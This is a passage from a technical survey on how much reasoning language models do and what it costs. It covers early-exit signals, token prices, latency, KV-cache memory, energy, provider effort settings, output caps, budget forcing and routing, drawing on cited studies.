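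A better signal costs less accuracy. In their tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues asked the model for its current answer after every step and stopped when the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This cut the average trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9, while accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 64.3%. (The saving doesn't include the cost of asking.)

They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% under this rule, and conclude that shorter reasoning isn't more stable. These figures can't describe the same traces before and after shortening. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking gives the share of traces that had the right answer at some point, and cutting the ends off traces couldn't raise that share from 76.6% to 82.7%.

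Guan and colleagues calculated how much a perfect stopping method could gain. They considered three strategies, assuming it was known which forced answers were right. With routing, the model reasons in full or not at all, depending on the question. A fixed budget sets a token limit for each question in advance, and early exit stops each trace at its own point. With full reasoning on every question, average accuracy was 72.3%.

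| Strategy | Highest possible accuracy | Share of thinking tokens needed to match full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 73% | 71.4% |
| Fixed budget | 76% | 35.0% |
| Early exit | 81% | 14.2% |

Each strategy can do everything the one above it can, so the order of the rows is guaranteed and only the sizes of the gaps are experimental findings. Even perfect routing would barely improve accuracy, whereas choosing the best point to cut each trace could add almost 9 points. Part of that gain is the noise described earlier, because a method that knows the results can pick whichever cut happened to produce lucky answers. The very low token figures also depend on this knowledge, because the method uses no tokens on questions the model will never solve, which no real method could identify with certainty.

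Guan and colleagues then adapted one published method for each strategy. ThinkSwitcher predicts from the question whether reasoning will help, Predictive Scheduling predicts a suitable budget, and ThinkBrake stops the reasoning when the model is almost ready to end it. They collected the results in a public benchmark, OTBench, so that others can test new methods on the same traces. All three methods fell below the best possible results for their strategy. Better predictions could close some of the gap, but closing the rest would require knowing the answer in advance.

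## What longer reasoning costs

Users pay for every thinking token, even if it doesn't improve the answer. They also wait while the model writes it, and the provider needs memory and electricity to produce it. The user's bill grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but on a busy server the provider's cost grows faster than that because memory is limited.

### The price of an answer

Providers list one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens. They charge for thinking tokens at the output price. A request therefore costs

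$$c = p_{\text{in}}\, n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,(n_{\text{thinking}} + n_{\text{answer}})$$

where $p$ is the price of a token and $n$ the number of tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, give an example from AIME 2025, a question about the odds of winning a lottery's grand prize. Both models in the table solved it by a similar method.

| Model | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens | Output price per million (dollars) | Output cost (cents) |
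|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 3 | 3.7 |

Each Gemini token cost less than a quarter as much as a GPT-5.2 token, but Gemini wrote twelve times as many, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much.

Thinking usually makes up most of the cost of a model's response. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared 151 runs of models on seven tests. In the median run with reasoning, thinking tokens accounted for 94.7% of the total cost of input and output. Most of these tests call for short answers, and the share was lower when the final answer was long.

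A cheap answer is no bargain if it is wrong, so several studies divide the cost by the number of correct answers:

$$\text{cost per correct answer} = \frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{number correct}} = \frac{\text{mean cost}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

*Token Arena* (2026) applies the same formula to energy, giving joules per correct answer. But a model can have a low average and still leave many problems unsolved. In the comparison of Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off, the model used about 11,300 tokens per correct answer with reasoning and 3,700 without it, but reasoning also let it solve 24 more problems in every hundred. Each additional correct answer took about 28,000 extra tokens. Whether to turn reasoning on depends on that last figure and on how much another correct answer is worth.

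### When a lower listed price costs more

The lottery question is part of a wider pattern. Chen and colleagues ran eight commercial models on nine sets of tasks and compared the cost of every pair of models on every set. They took the sum of the input and output prices as a model's listed price. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run, which they call a price reversal. In a revised version of the paper, which covers twelve sets of tasks, the figure is 32%. There they also identify a second major cause of price reversals, which is that some models take up to ten times as many rounds as others on tasks that require many rounds of interaction.

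If the cost of the input is negligible, model A costs more than model B whenever

$$\frac{\text{output tokens of A}}{\text{output tokens of B}} > \frac{\text{output price of B}}{\text{output price of A}}$$

Across the nine original sets, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 208.7 million thinking tokens, 6.1 times as many as GPT-5.2's 34.1 million. GPT-5.2's output price was only 4.7 times as high as Gemini's, so Gemini cost more in total, at $643 compared with $527.

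To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without charging for thinking tokens. The average number of reversals among the 28 pairs of models fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set, so thinking tokens account for most of the reversals but not all.

In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro despite its lower listed price, but Haiku ran with thinking switched off, which makes the comparison less informative. The largest gap cited between two models that both reasoned was a factor of 6.2. The analysis also treated cost separately from accuracy, so some of the more expensive models may have given more correct answers.

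### The same request at different prices

The price of a request is hard to predict, even for a single model. Chen and colleagues sent each AIME problem to three models six times. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times as many. Prompt length was almost useless for predicting cost.

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) studied this variation together with accuracy. On July 18, 2026, Moon sent each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems to Claude Sonnet 5 ten times, five with effort set to high and five with the effort setting left out. He also sent each problem once to GPT-5.6 Terra and once to Claude Fable 5, at their default effort. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

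| Model and effort | Accuracy | Mean cost per call (cents) | Median (cents) | Maximum (cents) | Cost per correct answer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 93.3% (77.9–99.2) | 2.3 (1.7–3.0) | 1.8 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 5, default | 91.3% (81.3–98.7) | 7.0 (4.4–10.1) | 4.1 | 53.3 | 7.7 |
| Sonnet 5, high | 92.7% (83.3–100) | 8.0 (5.1–11.6) | 4.2 | 58.7 | 8.7 |
| Fable 5, default | 100% (88.4–100) | 21.6 (11.2–36.7) | 10.5 | 198.9 | 21.6 |

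Asking for high effort raised Sonnet's mean cost by 1.03 cents per call (interval 0.20 to 1.97). Accuracy was 1.3 points higher (interval −2.7 to 4.7), so the data are compatible with a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

High is Sonnet 5's default effort according to Anthropic's documentation, so the two requests should have been equivalent, and comparing them doesn't test high effort against low. It is unclear why one cost more. The medians are almost equal, so the difference comes from a few expensive calls, and 30 problems are few for estimating how often those occur. The high-effort call also always came first in the queue, so a change in the service between calls could have contributed. Moon compared low and high effort on GPT-5.4-mini, but with only five problems. The model solved four of them at each setting, and the mean cost was 1.0 cent at low effort and 4.1 cents at high.

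Rare, expensive calls matter more for a budget than the difference between Sonnet's two conditions. Half of Fable 5's 30 calls cost 10.5 cents or less, but one cost 1.99 dollars, which was 31% of the total. But an expensive call isn't necessarily wasteful. On one problem, Sonnet's five high-effort calls cost between 0.06 and 39 cents, and the cheap ones were wrong while an expensive one was right. Without the effort setting, all five calls were cheap and wrong.

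Cost per correct answer also leaves out the harm that a wrong answer does. Fable cost almost nine times as much per correct answer as Terra, but it solved two problems that Terra missed, at an extra $2.89 each. If a mistake costs the user more than that, Fable is the better buy on these figures, although the accuracy intervals overlap.

### What the highest effort settings add

Wani and colleagues compare a model with and without reasoning by a measure they call the Token Economy Score:

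$$\text{TES} = \frac{\text{gain in accuracy, in points}}{\text{tokens with reasoning} \,/\, \text{tokens without}}$$

Five extra points for five times the tokens gives a score of 1, which they treat as the break-even point. That threshold is only a convention. The score also doesn't reflect absolute token counts. Going from 100 tokens to 500 is scored the same as going from 10,000 to 50,000, although the second increase adds a hundred times as many tokens.

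On average, reasoning scored best on AIME and worst on tests that mostly require recalled knowledge, such as MMLU-Pro. This makes sense, because a model can't work out a fact it never learned. The score fell at higher effort in every model family with several effort settings. The table shows the step to the highest setting on some of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields. The token multiples are approximate and are calculated from the published scores.

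| Model | Test | Effort | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium → xhigh | +1.5 | × 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium → xhigh | +2.3 | × 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | medium → xhigh | −0.5 | × 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA | high → xhigh | +0.3 | × 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA | high → max | −1.7 | × 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | HLE | high → max | +2.4 | × 1.6 |

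Wani and colleagues attribute the two declines to overthinking, but the changes are too small to support this. On the 198 GPQA questions, 1.7 points is about three questions. The MMLU-Pro result is more reliable because that test has 12,000 questions. GPT-5.2 used almost six times as many tokens on it to gain 1.5 points.

Easy problems offer even less room for improvement. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics. Reasoning models wrote 18 times as many tokens as other models and were sometimes less accurate. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models did no better at the high effort setting than at the low one. Srivastava and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of accuracy $A$ and token efficiency $E$, or $2AE/(A+E)$. This score is low whenever either part is low, so high accuracy can't make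 up for very long responses.

### Waiting for the answer

A model writes one token at a time, so the delay grows with the length of the trace. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two GPUs, where it produced about 48 tokens per second when handling one request at a time. Its AIME responses averaged 10,506 tokens with thinking on, which takes more than three and a half minutes at that speed. With thinking off, they averaged 5,991 tokens, which takes about two minutes.

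When the provider hides the reasoning, the user sees nothing while the model reasons. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5's median wait for the first visible token in one scenario was 0.9 seconds at minimal effort, 5.3 at low, 9.4 at medium and 22.3 at high. *Decision Models* (2026) reports a larger gap for Qwen3.5, whose median wait over 1,000 requests was 52 seconds with thinking and 0.28 seconds in fast mode. Delays have a long tail, as costs do. On the first 20 problems in Moon's study, Fable 5 had a median delay of 17.8 seconds and a maximum of just over eight minutes.

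People tolerate much less delay in conversation. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on simulated medical consultations and found that accuracy was highest with about 400 thinking tokens per turn. Generating those tokens took about four seconds, which is long enough to make a conversation feel sluggish, according to the paper.

In some settings a late answer cannot be used. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, simulated an automated laboratory in which Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject samples. If the answer missed the deadline, the system rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1 point. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers would have gained about 0.25 points on average over rejection, while those that arrived in time gained 0.05. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens would have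 gained 0.53, but none arrived in time.

The deadline thus removed the most valuable reasoning, and separate averages for speed and quality don't show this. Suppose half the answers arrive in time and the average gain across all answers is 0.2 points. Multiplying the two suggests a gain of 0.1 points per decision. But if the answers that arrive in time gain 0.05 points each and the late ones 0.35, the real gain is only 0.025 points per decision, because the late answers go unused.

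Longer visible answers, unlike longer hidden reasoning, also take more of the reader's time, which none of these studies measured. By a rough estimate, that time can be worth more than the price of the tokens. Training with a reward model lengthened Qwen3-8B's chat replies by almost 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes nearly four minutes to read, which is worth almost two dollars at 30 dollars an hour. The tokens would cost about 3 cents at 25 dollars per million. People skim, so the extra reading time is probably worth less than two dollars.

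### Why long traces fill the memory

To write the next token, a model uses attention to draw on earlier ones. In each layer it computes two sets of numbers for every token: keys, which determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which carry the information to pass on. The server stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with each token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

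$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{width of a head} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for keys and values. A model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

$$2 \times 64 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 262{,}144 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A trace of 10,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 GB of memory. A machine with 80 GB left after loading the model's weights can hold 30 such traces at once, or 152 traces of 2,000 tokens. *ReasonAlloc* (2026) reports the same effect on a single 24 GB GPU running DeepSeek's distilled eight-billion-parameter model. The GPU could handle four requests at once when each ran to about 8,000 tokens, but only two at 16,000.

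Long traces also slow the machine down because the model generally has to reread the whole cache for each new token. The total amount read over a trace of $n$ tokens grows with $n^2/2$. For the 10,000-token trace this comes to about 13 terabytes, and doubling the length would quadruple it. A server can read the weights once for many requests, but each request has its own cache. Singh points out that serving more users together therefore reduces how much weight data the server reads per request, but not how much cache data.

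Requests from other users can also make a reasoning trace miss its deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues sent batches of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, total output tripled, but the model generated each trace more slowly and started many of them later. A 45-second deadline then left time for about 600 tokens per answer, down from 1,500, and the share of thinking-mode answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

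### Energy

Turning on reasoning uses more energy mainly because the model writes more. With the server handling one request at a time, Luo and colleagues measured the energy used by the whole machine:

| Test | Thinking | Tokens per problem | Energy per problem (kJ) | Energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | on | 10,506 | 313.2 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 | off | 5,991 | 178.2 | 29.8 |
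| MATH-500 | on | 1,800 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| MATH-500 | off | 1,488 | 44.2 | 29.7 |

The 313 kilojoules used for an AIME problem equal 87 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for almost nine hours. But the server was being run inefficiently. When it handled many chat requests together, energy per token fell to 0.92 joules. Luo and colleagues also found that measuring only the GPUs misses 41% to 45% of the energy.

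On busy servers, a token in a long trace uses more energy than one in a short reply. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the energy Qwen3-32B used on one GPU for problem solving with reasoning turned on and for ordinary chat with it turned off. The problem-solving responses were 11 times as long and filled the GPU's memory, so it could serve only 128 requests at once instead of 512. Energy per token was 2.1 times as high, and each response used 2,192 joules, compared with 95 for a chat response. Because the tasks also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

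Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, isolated the effect of thinking by running the same weights on the same hardware with thinking on and off. Over 44 such pairs, thinking multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the mean score on seven tests by a median of 4.5 points. In eight pairs, the model scored lower with thinking, partly because more responses ran into the output limit.

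They also found that in very long responses, tokens in the last stretch took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those among the first 8,000. As the caches grew, the server could process fewer requests at once, but the GPUs still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. Luo and colleagues saw no such rise, probably because with a single request most of the work is reading the weights, which takes the same energy for every token.

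Token counts are an imperfect guide to energy use, particularly across models. Yang and Armour found that in 18% to 24% of pairs of models, the model that used fewer tokens used more energy. Among configurations that scored above 80% on AIME, energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours.

Long traces also make training more expensive, because reinforcement learning requires the model to write many attempts at each problem. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning processed about 18.7 billion tokens for the reasoning version and 564 million for the ordinary one. Attempts by the reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and writing them took 87% of the energy used in the training stages specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version.

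### Separating useful from surplus spending

A high cost per correct answer doesn't by itself mean that the model writes too much. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens into three parts:

$$E = 1000 \times \frac{P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})}{\text{mean tokens per response}}$$

On CogniLoad, a test in which the model tracks the changing circumstances of several people, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate (76% and 75%), but Gemini used more than twice as many tokens on average (14,416, compared with 6,232). Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first. Many weaker models finished but gave wrong answers. Shortening their reasoning would save money, but it wouldn't fix those errors, which are the main cause of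 their inefficiency.

Kaiser and colleagues also divided the number of tokens by the amount of work in each puzzle, measured by counting the conditions and changes a solver has to process. Models wrote between 13.7 and 127 tokens per unit of work. The extra tokens, compared with the model that wrote the fewest per unit, aren't all waste, because a weaker model may need smaller steps to reach the same answer.

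Truncation tests estimate the surplus more directly. Guan and colleagues found that 64% of thinking tokens came after accuracy had peaked. At a fixed price per token, those tokens would make up 64% of the cost of thinking. Their share of the energy could be larger, since later tokens can each use more energy. If energy per token rose steadily to three times its starting value over a trace, the last 64% of the tokens would use 76% of the energy.

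Although users can't stop a trace at the ideal point, they can compare settings. In the laboratory simulation, Barazandeh and colleagues first tested Haiku 5.5 without deadlines and measured how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Thinking at low effort raised the mean cost per decision from 0.031 to 0.055 cents and reduced the average shortfall from 0.268 to 0.057 points. High effort raised the cost to 0.075 cents without a detectable further improvement, and the data make a gain of more than about 0.02 points unlikely. Low effort therefore provided nearly all of the benefit for just over half of the extra spending. The researchers detected no benefit from thinking with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions in fast mode.

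## Controlling length when a model is used

Users and providers can limit how much a model reasons without changing its weights. The mildest method is to ask for brief reasoning in the prompt, and the strictest is to cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, even if it is unfinished. Other methods use the question or the reasoning so far to decide when the model should reason or stop.

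### Asking in the prompt

A request for short reasoning is part of the model's input, so it changes the probabilities of the tokens the model generates, including the marker that ends the reasoning. But nothing counts the tokens or stops the model when it reaches the requested length.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, prompted two Qwen3 models to keep their reasoning on GSM8K under a given number of tokens and measured how closely they followed that limit.

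| Limit in the prompt | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Asking Qwen3-8B to stay within a token limit reduced the length of its output but didn't reliably keep it under the limit. The model went over the 256-token limit on 82.5% of the problems and over the 1,024-token limit on 15.7%. It still wrote 41% less with the lower limit than with the higher one, with no loss of accuracy. The limit was a maximum, so a model that uses 735 tokens when allowed 1,024 has complied. Verma nevertheless concludes that the request failed in both directions, because the models overshot low limits and undershot high ones.

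On harder tasks the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters six sets of programming tasks. They allowed 32,000 output tokens per response and counted how often a model reached that limit while still reasoning, which they call overflow. They then tried adding four different instructions to the prompt:

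- Keep the reasoning brief.
- Use at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning.
- Consider a few aspects, such as inputs, outputs and edge cases, and don't reason step by step.
- Make a plan first and then carry it out.

The instruction to consider a few aspects reduced Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% of responses to 3.6%, with similar accuracy. But that instruction and the one asking for brevity lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B by 17 to 19 percentage points, even though it had rarely overflowed without them. The explicit 8,000-token limit did Qwen3-32B little harm, but it clearly reduced the share of traces longer than 8,000 tokens in only one model, OLMo3-7B, from 36% to 22%. OpenReason-7B overflowed more often with every instruction.

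Developers can also control reasoning length by adding an instruction to a single message. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to routine steps of a longer task and asking the model to think hard in the planning steps. It warns that the exact wording matters and recommends lowering the effort setting first.

### Effort settings

An effort setting can also work through the prompt, even though it looks like a separate control. Anthropic explains that in Claude models, the system writes the chosen level into the prompt. This has an advantage over a user's own wording because a developer can train the model to respond to a few fixed levels.

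Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested how much the effort level changes the length of the reasoning. They gave OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b six kinds of short problems at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the traces were about equally long at all three levels. Effort changed length more on tasks that produced longer traces, such as judging whether statements are consistent, but the task affected length far more than effort did. Average lengths differed about tenfold between tasks, and the order of the tasks from shortest to longest was the same at every level.

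Hu and Wang conclude that effort sets an upper limit on length, while training determines how much the model writes below that limit. This would explain why short traces didn't change. But a general tendency towards brevity could produce the same result if arithmetic traces contain little that can be left out. An upper limit would also make long traces cluster just below it, but the reported averages can't show whether they do.

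The effort setting has had much larger effects in newer commercial models. In tests by Wani and colleagues, GPT-5.2 used two to six times as many tokens at its highest setting as at medium. Newer models may respond more strongly to the setting, or the problems, which differed from Hu and Wang's, may leave more room for extra reasoning.

### What the providers offer

The table combines the settings in Anthropic's *Effort*, OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

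| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts only some) | minimal, low, medium, high |
| Default | high; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | medium on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna | high on Gemini 3.1 Pro; medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Some models without an off switch | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
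| A model with one | Claude Haiku 5.5, at high effort or below | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

All three companies combine these levels with adaptive reasoning, in which the model also adjusts how much it reasons to suit each request. The level therefore influences the amount of reasoning without fixing it. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget." According to a newer version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, even the highest levels don't guarantee that the model will think on a particular request, and thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

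Some of the lowest settings don't switch reasoning off completely. Google's minimal level usually prevents thinking but doesn't guarantee it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that removes the thinking before a response, but the model still writes short progress updates when it uses tools.

Lowering the effort setting on Claude models reduces calls to tools such as search, as well as reasoning. At low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is also more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of the visible reply on Claude Fable 5.2 and advises users to ask for shorter replies in the prompt.

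Token budgets for thinking are disappearing from these products. Gemini 2.5 models and some older Claude models still accept one, but Google warns that the model may use more or fewer tokens, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget as a target. The Anthropic models in the table now return an error if a request sets a budget.

Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, found that a Gemini 3 model given only the old numerical budget ran at its default level without reporting an error, so a developer could believe that a limit was in force when it wasn't. Developers also have to test their settings again after changing models, because levels with the same name can produce different amounts of thinking. Anthropic says this is the case for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

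In *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash produced traces of more than 60,000 tokens on trivial prompts at the low thinking level. This is weak evidence, because the cause is unknown and an active search tool may have contributed. But a thinking level without a hard token limit wouldn't prevent such a trace.

### Caps that cut the output off

A cap on output tokens stops generation once the response reaches the limit, even mid-sentence. It doesn't signal the model to shorten its reasoning or start the answer, so if the reasoning uses all the allowed tokens, the user gets no answer.

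Verma's results on GSM8K show how requesting a length limit differs from enforcing one. When asked in the prompt to use at most 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-8B used 433 and got 92.0% of the problems right. In a separate run with thinking on, Verma capped the entire output at 256 tokens. The model used all 256 on reasoning every time, and accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. With thinking off, accuracy was 51.6% under the same cap and 92.0% under a cap of 512.

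A token limit that suits ordinary answers can be far too low for a reasoning model. OpenAI warns developers that they may pay for the input and the reasoning without receiving any visible text. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using a model.

Even a very high cap on output tokens may not leave enough room for the answer. Potash tested models on a guessing game in which one copy of a model reads up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs and has to identify a secretly chosen one by asking yes/no questions. A second copy sees only the chosen paragraph and answers. At the high setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose own output limit was 64,000 tokens, used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning in a single call and ran out of output tokens before it finished its visible answer.

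Potash reports that raising the cap didn't help because the reasoning grew to fill it, and ran the model at medium effort instead. The lower figure of 30,000 tokens probably comes from calls with a lower cap, since it would have left more than half of a 64,000-token limit unused. Potash doesn't report a controlled comparison of caps, so it is unclear whether the reasoning expanded with the cap or was too long for every cap tried.

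An output cap also covers only one request. An agent that uses tools may send dozens of requests during a task, each with its own cap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an allowance for the whole task, such as 64,000 tokens. As the model approaches this limit, it is supposed to summarise its findings and finish instead of stopping mid-action. The budget is advisory, so the cost is less certain, but the chance of a usable result is better.

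### Traces that never reach an answer

Twist and colleagues studied what happens in responses that run out of tokens. They set the limit at 32,000 tokens so that the failures wouldn't be caused by a tight limit. On several combinations of model and test, more than half of the responses still used all 32,000 tokens on reasoning.

Overflow was common on competition programming and generally rare on small functions, although OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of the small-function tasks. Among the three Qwen3 models, overflow fell sharply as model size increased. Several models also overflowed often on a test where they only had to find an input that makes a short function return a given value. That answer takes very few tokens, which suggests that long programs weren't the main cause of overflow.

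Most of these traces had stopped making progress. Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the responses that overflowed ended in a loop, defined as a repeating passage of at least 2,000 characters with at least three full repetitions. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still gave an answer, 1% did.

This suggests a safeguard that needs little computation: stopping the reasoning when repetition appears. Twist and colleagues checked only the ends of finished traces, so their test can't show how often a model enters a loop and later escapes. They also had the models pick the most probable token every time, which makes loops more likely than random sampling does, so the overflow rates may be lower in ordinary use.

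### Forcing the transition to an answer

A forced transition sets a limit on the reasoning but leaves room for the answer. It works like this:

1. The model reasons as usual until it finishes or reaches a budget of $B$ thinking tokens.
2. If it is still reasoning at that point, the software appends the marker that normally ends the reasoning.
3. The model continues from the marker and writes its answer with the tokens that remain.

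If the total limit is 32,000 tokens and $B$ is 8,000, a trace cut off at $B$ leaves 24,000 tokens for the answer. Twist and colleagues credit this technique, called budget forcing, to the 2025 paper *s1* by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues used it both to shorten reasoning and to prolong it in the experiment where they added "Wait".

Twist and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 28,000 thinking tokens. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. CodeReason-7B's accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher with a moderate budget than with no budget, and its average output fell from about 20,000 tokens to 13,000. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B were also more accurate with a suitable budget, while the larger Qwen models roughly matched their accuracy without one.

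Part of the gain comes from interrupting loops, because a model that would never have stopped is forced to answer. That answer can also draw on what the model worked out before it began to repeat itself.

The best budget depended on the model and the task. Several models kept improving on competition problems as the budget grew. On short questions about code, the Qwen models got most of the benefit within the first few thousand tokens, and OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. Twist and colleagues chose each model's best budget after seeing its results on these tests, so a developer who has to choose in advance will probably get somewhat worse results.

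Llama-R1-8B averaged about 15,000 tokens per response when it reasoned freely and 7,900 with its best budget. This gives a better idea of the saving than the number of tokens per correct answer, which fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The 300,000 is an average of six separate ratios, and a test on which the model solves almost nothing can make one of them enormous. The model was right about 29% of the time when it reasoned freely, so dividing its average response length by its overall accuracy gives roughly 52,000 tokens per correct answer.

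Forcing a transition requires control over the generation process, which users have when they run an open model but not when they use a service with hidden reasoning. The marker also doesn't guarantee a short response. When Ding and colleagues had a small model skip its thinking section, the model wrote most of its working in the answer instead.

### Choosing between reasoning and a direct answer

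In routing, a small classifier or the model itself reads the question and selects a mode before any reasoning starts. For an open model such as Qwen3, selecting the direct mode can mean inserting an empty thinking section, so the response starts with the answer. Adaptive thinking in commercial models also includes this kind of decision, since the model may skip reasoning on a simple request.

The router needs to predict how much reasoning will help, which is different from how difficult the question is. If the model will get a difficult question wrong with or without reasoning, then reasoning only uses more tokens.

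An invented example shows what a good router could save. Suppose reasoning changes a wrong answer to a right one on 20% of requests and takes 10,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a direct answer. A router sends 90% of those requests to the reasoning mode, along with 10% of the others. It then uses reasoning on 26% of all requests, and the average response takes

$$0.26 \times 10{,}000 + 0.74 \times 1{,}000 = 3{,}340 \text{ tokens}$$

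This is a third of the cost of always reasoning. In return, the router misses a benefit on 2% of requests.

The benefit of reasoning varies greatly between tasks and models. Twist and colleagues found that reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen models by an average of 34 points on short questions about code, while NVIDIA's two models often did better on those questions with reasoning off. On simple functions and everyday library code, neither mode was consistently better. A fixed rule for each model and type of task could therefore avoid some unnecessary reasoning without a classifier.

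Routing can't improve accuracy much if reasoning usually helps or does no harm, which is why even the perfect router that Guan and colleagues considered barely raised accuracy. A router also has to decide before the model starts work on a question, and some questions look simple until then.

### Signals for stopping early

Early exit leaves the decision until the reasoning is under way. At intervals, the software checks some sign that the model has settled on an answer, and ends the reasoning if the sign is strong enough. Four signs are common:

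- **Trial answers.** The software inserts the end marker, lets the model write a short answer, and then removes both and resumes the reasoning. If several trial answers in a row agree, it stops.
- **Confidence.** The software looks at the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of a trial answer and stops when their average is high.
- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers.
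- **The model's own stop signal.** The software reads the probability of the end marker at each point and stops when it is high enough, even if another token is slightly more probable.

If $p_a$ is the probability of answer $a$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

For three answers with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy is 0.39. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10. Some methods apply the formula to the next token instead, which takes less computation because the model already produces those probabilities. But a low value may then mean only that the next token is easy to predict.

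All four signs indicate whether the model has settled on an answer, not whether the answer is right. A mistake early in the trace can make a wrong answer look nearly certain, and stopping early then removes the chance to correct it. The threshold therefore matters a great deal. Caldarella and colleagues waited for five identical trial answers and lost far less accuracy than Zhai and colleagues, who required only two matching steps.

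Trial answers also use tokens. Generating a 20-token trial answer after every 200 tokens of reasoning adds 10% to the token count, so stopping early has to save more than that to be worthwhile.

### SAGE, step by step

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, developed a method that relies on the model's own stop signal. They argue that a model can often recognise a good place to stop, but that ordinary generation misses it because the software follows only one line of text. Their method, SAGE, follows several at once. It scores a partial trace of $k$ tokens by the average log-probability of those tokens:

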